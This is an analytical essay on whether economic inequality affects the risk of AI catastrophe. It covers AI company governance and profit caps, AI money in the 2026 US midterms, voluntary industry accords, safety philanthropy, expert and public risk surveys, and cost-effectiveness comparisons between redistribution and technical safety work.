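Statistics across countries describe what is typical of dozens of societies, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most powerful AI systems. China was not a democracy in 1995, so it is not in Rau and Stokes's data, and the pathway through democratic erosion does not apply to it. The United States already counts as a country whose democracy has eroded, and the study estimates how inequality affects the chance of erosion, not whether reducing inequality would reverse it.

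A rough calculation shows how small the effect might be even if the whole pathway were real. If an American reform lowered the probability of erosion from 8.4% to 7.4%, and erosion doubled the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 20%, the reform would lower the overall risk by a tenth of a percentage point (1% × 10%). Reducing American inequality to Sweden's level would lower it by about 0.4 points. Those reductions would be valuable given what is at stake, but the assumption that erosion doubles the risk is invented, and no existing data could be used to estimate the real effect.

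How well this evidence applies to AI also depends on the kind of disaster. Studies of COVID-19 are directly relevant to a pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen, because the same crowded homes and unaffordable clinics would make it deadlier. If developers lost control of a system capable of killing everyone, better hospitals and more trust between neighbours would make little difference. Almost all the protection would have to come from developers, and from the few governments able to restrain them, before the system was running.

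Kemp's comments on AI are about this concentration of control. In the 2025 talk he said that three firms dominate AI, and described the problem as "few hands, global consequences". He has also imagined a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans deciding whether to carry out the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some physicists feared a small chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere, and Kemp thinks the jury would almost certainly have refused. A country's Gini coefficient is little help in judging whether the people who run AI companies would accept that kind of check, or whether their money lets them avoid it.

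## How concentrated money has shaped AI companies and AI policy

The AI industry's own record is more direct evidence on these questions. AI companies have tried several ways of limiting what investors earn or control, and AI investors have spent heavily to influence AI laws. The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody can observe the same industry in a more equal economy. OpenAI might have done exactly what it did in California even in a country with Sweden's income distribution. These cases show some of what concentrated money did and failed to do, but any comparison with a more equal world has to be inferred.

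### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, chief executive Sam Altman apparently said in 2021 that these had fallen to single-digit multiples.

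The stated purpose was to ensure that most of the value OpenAI created would benefit everyone. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, quotes Altman's explanation from 2020. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might end up with everything of value the future would ever produce, and that no single group of investors should own that much.

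A cap on returns can also make investors more cautious. Suppose a company can choose between a safe plan that returns 50 times the investment and a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times and a 90% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the gamble has the higher expected return, at 100 times the investment. If returns are capped at 100 times, the gamble's expected return falls to 10 times, so the safe plan is better. But a cap that high does nothing to discourage haste while returns are still far below it.

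OpenAI doesn't seem to have been more careful than rivals without a profit cap. The Decoder reports that leading researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left while the cap was in force and warned that the company was putting growth ahead of safety. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen as saying OpenAI had rushed risky technology to market "far more so than for-profit competitors like Microsoft and Google." Weissman was campaigning against the company, and OpenAI might have moved even faster without a cap. Still, the case is some evidence that profit limits alone don't make a company cautious.

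In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the cap. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." The race models suggest the opposite, since sharing the prize matters most when companies have rivals. Altman may still have been right that the cap no longer made financial sense. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that recent investors had made its removal a condition of their funding. A company that is alone in capping returns has to compete for investment with companies that don't, which is why Bova and colleagues wanted a windfall clause to take effect only if every competitor signed.

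Since October 2025, all shareholders have held ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Whether the public gained or lost from this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion, and they would have been paid first.

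| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it is worth more. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap at very high valuations. But it would still get less than under the old arrangement if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which is the case Altman was worried about in 2020.

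The safeguards that concern safety more directly mostly survived. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but kept it after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee still oversees the whole organisation. Public officials did restrain a very rich company here, but it is less clear how effective the restraint is, because when the company restructured, every Foundation director except the chair of the safety committee was also due to sit on the company's board.

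### Anthropic's owners and its public offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead doesn't cap investors' returns but gives most of them little control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect three. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters.

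Nobody can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market. This removes one way for private wealth to influence AI, but only by concentrating power in a small group of founders and trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

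Investors without votes can still affect a company through the money it owes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Seven technology companies, most of them suppliers, bought another $26 billion of stock. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. It has enough cash to survive a slow year or two, but to honour those contracts in the long run it would have to sell far more AI than it does now, even if a founder controlled all the votes.

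The filing also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust" and destabilise relations between countries (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence that the danger is real. It does show that Anthropic is going ahead despite acknowledging the danger. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that reason in much the same way.

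Wealth may also have helped Anthropic refuse a dangerous government demand. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The uses it objected to included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk, and the two sides were still in court when Anthropic filed to go public. A company that depended on government contracts would have found it harder to refuse. Some people will be glad that a private company could resist, and others will object that unelected founders should not decide what an elected government may do. Either way, the case is evidence against the assumption that public control would always be more cautious than private control.

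### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Concentrated wealth could weaken AI regulation through elections. American law allows super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million, as Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*. The group supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

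A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so money from the AI industry funded both sides. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future, a network that wanted weaker rules, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

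After that, Leading the Future became more timid. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, but that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount, $4.8 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

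Some accounts of the election give larger figures. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals include spending by cryptocurrency companies, which account for about two thirds of the $250 million, so they are better evidence about that industry than about AI.

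This evidence suggests that elite capture is harder than it might seem, at least when voters are paying attention. But the money may still have had an effect. A legislator who watched Bores face $8.1 million of hostile spending may decide not to write a safety bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. Lobbying and personal access to officials are also less visible than advertising. The $79 million is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its offering, so AI companies and their investors could easily afford to try again on a much larger scale.

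### The White House Accord and the industry's own proposals

The main federal agreement with the industry so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls would follow by the end of January 2027.

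The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, which is why it fails to slow the race in Gan's model. It also doesn't cover any Chinese developers. The companies hire their own auditors, an arrangement that has worked badly in finance. Before 2008, rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that issued them. A regulator could avoid this problem by assigning the auditors and paying them through a levy on the companies.

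But concentration probably made the accord easier to reach. A president can meet with six chief executives at once, and all six companies can afford an audit. An industry of 200 small developers might have had less influence in Washington, but it would also have been harder to inspect.

Leaders of wealthy companies have also proposed going further. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This seems to conflict with Brockman's donations to a group that wants light regulation, though someone can favour an agreement among developers while opposing state laws. A sceptic would add that developers can rewrite their own agreement more easily than state laws.

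The proposal can be both self-interested and sincere. In most of the race models, every developer gains from a limit that also binds its rivals, so rich owners have good reason to ask for one. OpenAI made a related promise years ago, to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. It has not yet had to decide whether to keep that promise with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

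### Donors and the safety field

The AI safety field is the strongest evidence that large fortunes can reduce the danger. Its biggest private funder has long been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In one 2025 call for proposals, it offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research. Governments funded very little of this work in the field's early years, so if they had taxed that fortune away in 2015, much of the research would probably not have happened.

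*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the OpenAI Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to limit AI's risks. If only a tenth went to AI resilience, that would be $2.5 billion, more than 60 times the 2025 call. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections.

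Donors worried about AI also helped create OpenAI, now one of the leading companies in the AI race. According to *Not for Private Gain*, OpenAI raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit from people who believed in its mission. Its founders' main fear was that Google would build AGI first. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the fund, joined its board. These donors may have made OpenAI more careful, but they may also have given Google a serious competitor years earlier than it would otherwise have had one. It is uncertain whether they increased or reduced the risk overall, and adding up safety grants can't settle the question.

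A newer difficulty is that much of the money donors have promised consists of shares in AI companies. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion a few days after the offering. If the shares lost half their value, so would the donations. A safety organisation that depended on such gifts would lose income if governments slowed AI down, even if its own research recommended slowing down. Government grants would not have this flaw, though officials can have their own reasons to want AI quickly.

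### Would a different economy remove the race?

O'Neill and colleagues' *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* traces the danger from advanced AI to the economy as a whole. Companies that depend on growth compete for profit and market dominance, and the paper argues that these incentives conflict with safety. It recommends "satisficing", or meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising a single goal. This would mean limiting the energy or computing power that AI may use, building specialised tools instead of systems that act on their own, and capping incomes or wealth. The leading laboratories would become nonprofits, or governments would take over AI development, perhaps through an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

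The paper warns that an AI trained on the idea of endless growth might pursue it at humanity's expense. This part of the argument is too literal, because developers train their models to predict text and then to complete tasks and satisfy users, not to maximise GDP. The more plausible worry is that economic pressure to grow will lead a company to test its models less thoroughly.

OpenAI is an awkward case for the proposal to turn laboratories into nonprofits. A nonprofit has controlled it from the beginning, yet the paper names it as one of the companies in the arms race. Nonprofit control of one company did not remove its competitors or its need for expensive computers. Converting every laboratory at once, or capping everyone's computing power, would avoid that problem, but only in the countries that agreed to do it.

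The paper is most open to objection where it describes the arms race as one between companies. If the United States adopted a post-growth economy and China did not, American officials would still fear Chinese AI weapons. Nationalisation could make matters worse. To support nationalisation, the paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who found it insane to let a start-up build superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner wants the government involved largely so that the United States can stay ahead of China. A state project with that aim might race as hard as any company, even without the profit motive.

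China itself is a partial test, because rich people own much of its AI industry too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies with billionaire founders. But wealth protects owners from the state less in China than in the United States. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the $37 billion share offering of Ant Group, a financial company that Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to start. No American regulator has done anything similar to an AI company. Since 2023, Chinese chatbots that could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment before the public can use them.

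Yet Chinese developers have still joined the race. They have also released many of their best models openly, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. The government wants the country to lead the world in AI, and its reviews have focused on political content. So weakening the political power of private wealth does not seem enough to stop a race, much as small income gaps did not stop the Soviet Union from building weapons. It might still make a race easier to stop, because no company could resist an order from the leadership, but only if the leadership decided to give one.

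### Proposals to share the gains

A more modest approach would leave the economy as it is and divide the profits from AI more widely. Anthropic went partway towards this in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which committed 5% of its shares to a new fund. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. If each rise is measured from the last, a tenfold increase in value would include five of them, and the fund could reach 15%. The fund's share can therefore grow with the company's value, as it would under a windfall clause.

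The fund differs, however, in who controls it. Anthropic owns it outright, and its board decides whether to make the later additions. A rival that lost the race would have no say over the money, so the fund gives it little reason to slow down. The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the offering price, and giving them away would leave each founder with about $4 billion. But the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and nobody could sue a founder who changed their mind.

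Public versions of the same idea are less advanced. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2021 Altman proposed something similar for the whole economy. Under his plan, large American companies would give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all adult citizens. A company worth $1.5 trillion would give $37.5 billion in the first year, or about $140 for each adult. After twenty years the fund would own roughly 40% of the company, compared with the 5% Anthropic has set aside.

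| Way of sharing | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | OpenAI had one from 2019 and dropped it in 2025 |
| Shares for a charitable body | The OpenAI Foundation holds 26%, and Anthropic's fund 5% |
| Founders' personal pledges | Anthropic's founders have pledged 80%, without legal force |
| Public wealth fund | Alaska has one for oil, but a fund for AI is only a proposal |
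| Taxes on AI profits | Ordinary company taxes apply, and special taxes on AI or its chips are proposals |
| International sharing | Proposals such as a laboratory modelled on CERN |

Corporate taxes deserve more attention in this debate. The US federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a larger claim on a successful AI company than Anthropic's fund has, and the company can't revoke that claim. For now, though, a company spending heavily on computers can deduct much of the cost and may owe little tax for years.

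A tax or a national fund could do a lot for people who lose their jobs to AI, and it might protect public trust. It would do less for safety if the most dangerous race is between countries. Americans would receive the dividends, so a Chinese government that expected to come second would have just as much reason to hurry. Only sharing the gains internationally would change that, and governments have done less to carry out that proposal than any other.

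## What surveys of experts and the public show

Surveys can measure how much people worry about AI and what they want governments to do about it, but not whether inequality makes a catastrophe more likely, because respondents have no AI catastrophes to compare across equal and unequal societies. Beliefs can still affect the risk, however. Worried voters can change who governs, and in the race models, a developer takes less care the more it fears a rival winning.

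### How the Delphi panel worked

A Delphi study asks a panel of experts the same questions several times. The experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and the comments help people notice when they have misunderstood a question. But the method can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has, and experts may converge simply because they have read the same comments.

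*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The survey covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Experts estimated likelihood and severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

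Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Fifteen points on "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance of catastrophic harm. They did this once for a future with no new measures against AI risks and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

In the study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a less tangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Any one of these was enough, because MIT FutureTech, which helped run the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied.

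The panel may have been unusually worried, because its members were specialists in AI risk and some had nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The paper also cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Of the 211 experts whose region the paper lists, two were from Africa and three from Latin America, which is a serious weakness when the subject is inequality between countries. Only nine worked for leading AI companies.

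### Where inequality, power, racing and loss of control rank

Loss of control is closest to the category of AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, though "dangerous capabilities" also covers part of it.

| Risk | Experts in that area | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
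| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 80 | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 3.44 or lower | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive racing | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 3.44 or lower | over 10% | 11% |

The exact order means little because the five highest severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49, and the 95% confidence intervals for concentrated power (12% to 25%) and racing (12% to 22%) are almost the same.

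All the experts, whatever their speciality, also chose up to three risks that worried them most. An even spread of choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and concentrated power came second with 23.5%. Inequality and unemployment, racing, and AI with its own goals were outside the top five. The panel therefore seems more worried about who controls AI than about how income is distributed, although the two concerns partly overlap because the definition of concentrated power also mentions "increased societal inequality".

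Mitigations changed the order of the risks. They cut the estimated risk from racing by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by only about two fifths. The paper's caveat that higher risks have more room to fall can't explain this difference, because concentrated power started slightly higher. The experts may think ordinary policy can calm a race more easily than spread power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as technical safeguards. The evidence from these estimates is weak because the two groups of raters were small and the brief description of "pragmatic mitigations" left each expert to imagine different policies.

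The panel's figures for inequality, including the 11%, cover harms far smaller than extinction, so they are not estimates of the chance that inequality will lead to extinction or anything close to it. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. Another treated scams that cost the world $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. By contrast, Arnscheidt and colleagues' benchmark for a global catastrophe is about 820 million deaths. According to the Delphi paper, forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%.

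Adding the risks together would also be misleading, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns. Treating eighteen 10% risks as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap. If developers racing each other released a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen, the same disaster could count under racing, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

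The experts did not estimate how inequality affects the other 23 risks, which is the main limitation of using their estimates to support the claim that inequality makes AI more dangerous. A future panel could ask its members whether they would change their estimate for uncontrolled AI if the United States had Sweden's income distribution. Their answers would still be opinions, but they would have to give reasons that other people could check.

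On a scale of 1 to 5, the panel typically rated the vulnerability of AI users and the wider public at 4 or 5, that of general-purpose AI developers at 3 or 4, and that of suppliers of computing power and data at 2. It rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers and governments at 4 or 5, and that of the affected public at 2 or 3. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer.

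This supports the idea that owners and executives accept dangers that fall mainly on others. The idea is most convincing for harms such as fraud and unemployment, which a rich owner can be fairly safe from. The experts thought even suppliers of computing power were less protected from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks, and nobody would be protected from extinction.

### American voters and AI researchers

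*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey that covered both inequality and catastrophe. In it, 396 registered American voters and about 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios "in the next decade or two". In one scenario, AI led to extreme income inequality because its gains went overwhelmingly to people who were already very wealthy. Others included a terrorist attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, a war between the United States and China, and human extinction.

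Voters thought the 18 risks were both more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. The gap was about twice as large for damage (a coefficient of 0.65 in the statistical model) as for likelihood (0.31). Both groups thought existential disasters were much less likely than economic and ethical harms, which included monopolies and extreme inequality, but would be much worse if they happened. Voters were also more likely than researchers to want AI development to slow down.

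It is unclear how much of the gap is due to expertise. The researchers came from around the world, had an average age of 32, and were mostly men, while the voters were all American and had an average age of 44. Only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited agreed to take part. The survey dates from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it is better evidence of early reactions to AI than of opinion in 2026.

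Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters who considered one kind of risk likely, whether economic, political or catastrophic, often considered the others likely too, while researchers treated many of these risks as more independent. This could mean that many voters believe economic trouble leads to worse problems, which would be close to the claim that inequality raises the risk of catastrophe. But the same pattern would appear if some people gave high numbers to everything and others gave low numbers. Asking people directly whether one problem causes another would distinguish these explanations.

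More than half of voters and more than half of researchers wanted international bodies to manage most of the risk. About 26% of voters chose AI companies, compared with 15% of researchers, so less than a quarter of voters can have chosen national governments. That low share gives some reason to doubt that public trust in government will restrain developers, but each person could choose only one answer, so a voter who preferred an international body might still trust Congress more than OpenAI.

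### Differences by income and country

The economic models imply that poorer people should accept more danger from AI than rich people if they expect to share in the growth, but poorer people may also have less to live on if they lose a job. A poll finding that poorer people feared AI more would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing whom they expected to benefit.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used income and education to make their sample resemble the electorate, but they compared voters with researchers rather than richer voters with poorer ones. Their sample was also too small for a useful comparison by income. After weighting, the 396 voters provide about as much information as 141 people chosen at random. If half of these were richer and half poorer, support for slowing AI would have to differ by about 17 percentage points before the gap could be distinguished from chance. To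 have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, a poll would need about 1,600 people in each income group, and more if it also needed weighting.

Comparing countries is even harder. A poll of 30 countries provides only 30 Gini coefficients, no matter how many people it includes, and confounders such as how much people use AI could explain a link between inequality and fear of AI.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

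Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to DIZH, a Zurich digital research initiative, the participants came from the United States and Britain. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

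The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce awareness of present problems. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong makes a more general claim: *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

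The experiments were large enough to make a big distraction effect unlikely. If each group being compared had about 1,000 people, the researchers would probably have detected a fall in concern of an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by the standards of psychology. But reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years. The immediate harms that DIZH mentions are job loss and discrimination, so the result probably applies to worries about inequality too, but the experiments did not test those worries directly.

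People can worry about two risks more easily than they can act on both, and a campaign with one advertisement has to choose its subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect extinction to their own lives.

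This is consistent with voters' rating of existential disasters as the most damaging harm, since they also thought such disasters less likely than other harms. It suggests that public pressure on AI companies is more likely to come from economic worries than from fear of extinction. Like the backlash against AI infrastructure, that pressure would not necessarily make AI safer.

The experiments on headlines also do not settle whether legislators and funders neglect one problem when they take up another. A person can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about wages, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for everything else. To test for this neglect, researchers would have to compare bills, hearings and grants before and after a surge of warnings about extinction.

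## Should distributional justice take priority over technical safety?

Whether distributional justice should take priority over technical safety depends on who is asking, even if a more equal world would be a little safer from AI. A donor with $100 million wants to know where the money will do the most good. A government can fund both, so it mainly has to decide how much attention each deserves. A philosopher may set budgets aside and ask whether an unfair division of AI's gains is a greater wrong than a neglected danger of extinction. The answers can differ, since someone could think extinction the greater evil and still give to a campaign for redistribution because safety laboratories already had all the money they could use.

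### Where the next dollar should go

Donors often compare causes by three factors, which the careers advice group 80,000 Hours defines in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, or "solvability", is the fraction of the problem that doubling the present effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem gets now. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

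Distributional justice and technical safety can be compared by estimating how much good an extra dollar would do in each. This estimate is the product of three quantities: the good done per percent of the problem solved, the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and the percent increase in resources per extra dollar.

An extra $100 million would increase the budget of a $200 million field by 50%, but the budget of a $1 trillion welfare state by only 0.01%. People also tend to fund the best opportunities first, so later money usually achieves less.

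By this measure, redistribution looks like a poor choice, since governments already spend trillions on it. But far fewer people seem to work on treaties to share AI's gains between countries, so this narrower cause might be as neglected as technical safety. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, so people can define the problems in ways that favour the cause they prefer. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with little justification. Comparing two specific projects avoids some of these difficulties.

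Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%. This is also Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI over a century, which Shulman and Thornley use in the calculations in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* A donor can spend $100 million on a political campaign or on technical research. The campaign has a 1% chance of winning a reform that would cut the risk from 10% to 9.8%, so its expected reduction is 1% of 0.2, or 0.002 percentage points. The research would cut the risk from 10% to 9.99%, a reduction of 0.01 points, which is five times as large.

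The campaign reduces the risk more than the research does if its chance of success is above 5%, or if the reform is powerful enough. These figures show how the campaign's reduction, in percentage points, depends on the power of the reform. The research reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points in every case.

| Campaign's chance of success | Reform cuts the risk by a hundredth | By a fiftieth | By a tenth |
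|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

All of these inputs are guesses that nobody has measured. The 10% doesn't affect which project ranks higher, because both remove a fraction of whatever the risk is, but the other numbers do. Research can fail, and it can even increase the risk if it makes models more useful and so speeds up their release. The reform could backfire too. If there were a 30% chance that it raised the risk by as much as it was supposed to lower it, the campaign's expected reduction in risk would be only 0.0008 points, and its chance of success would have to exceed 12.5% for it to beat the research.

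The comparison has so far left out the benefits of redistribution that are unrelated to extinction. Shulman and Thornley's method gives a rough way to include them. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and calculate that cutting the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the total is $646 billion.

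At that rate, the research's advantage of 0.008 points is worth about $52 billion. A campaign with a 1% chance of success would make up the difference if the reform's other benefits were worth about $5.2 trillion, or $260 billion a year for twenty years before discounting. That is less than 1% of American GDP, and a large redistribution could plausibly be worth that much to the people it helped.

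A donor who gives great weight to future generations would reach a different answer. On the scale 80,000 Hours uses, the reform would have to raise the incomes of the world's poorest 2 billion people by a combined $2.4 trillion to make up the same difference. So people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about where the money should go.

### What governments should attend to

A government is in a different position because the safety work is so cheap. Shulman and Thornley list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect the measures together to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would be worth more than the cost even if only American lives counted. AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion of this, or about $3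 a year for each American. On the same cautious assumptions, that part would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 0.0016 percentage points.

They oppose governments putting the distant future above everything else. Such a government would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and it would lose the support of most of its citizens. Their case for safety spending is therefore compatible with a generous welfare state. Redistribution also costs a country less than the amount budgeted for it, because moving $100 billion from rich households to poor ones doesn't use up $100 billion of resources.

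Political and research attention is harder to expand than money. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers can't study every danger at once. They would put AI's effects on workers, privacy and political freedom ahead of extinction. Robeyns, who is concerned with ecologically sustainable development, wants reducing inequality to be a central priority of national and international policy.

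Both positions leave room for technical safety. Finance ministries and tax committees handle redistribution, while a safety institute needs a few hundred specialists whom no finance ministry would employ. Redistribution and safety work would compete directly only for things like a leader's time at a summit or a place in a crowded legislative session. Legislators might have to take up an urgent AI bill before a tax reform that could wait a year, or the reverse.

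### Which wrong is worse

Extinction would kill poor people along with everyone else and end any chance of a fairer world later. If wrongs are ranked by how much harm they do, extinction is clearly worse than economic injustice. But people can have obligations to each other that don't depend on the size of the harm. A company that has underpaid its workers owes them the money, and it can't settle that debt by giving the same sum to a safety laboratory.

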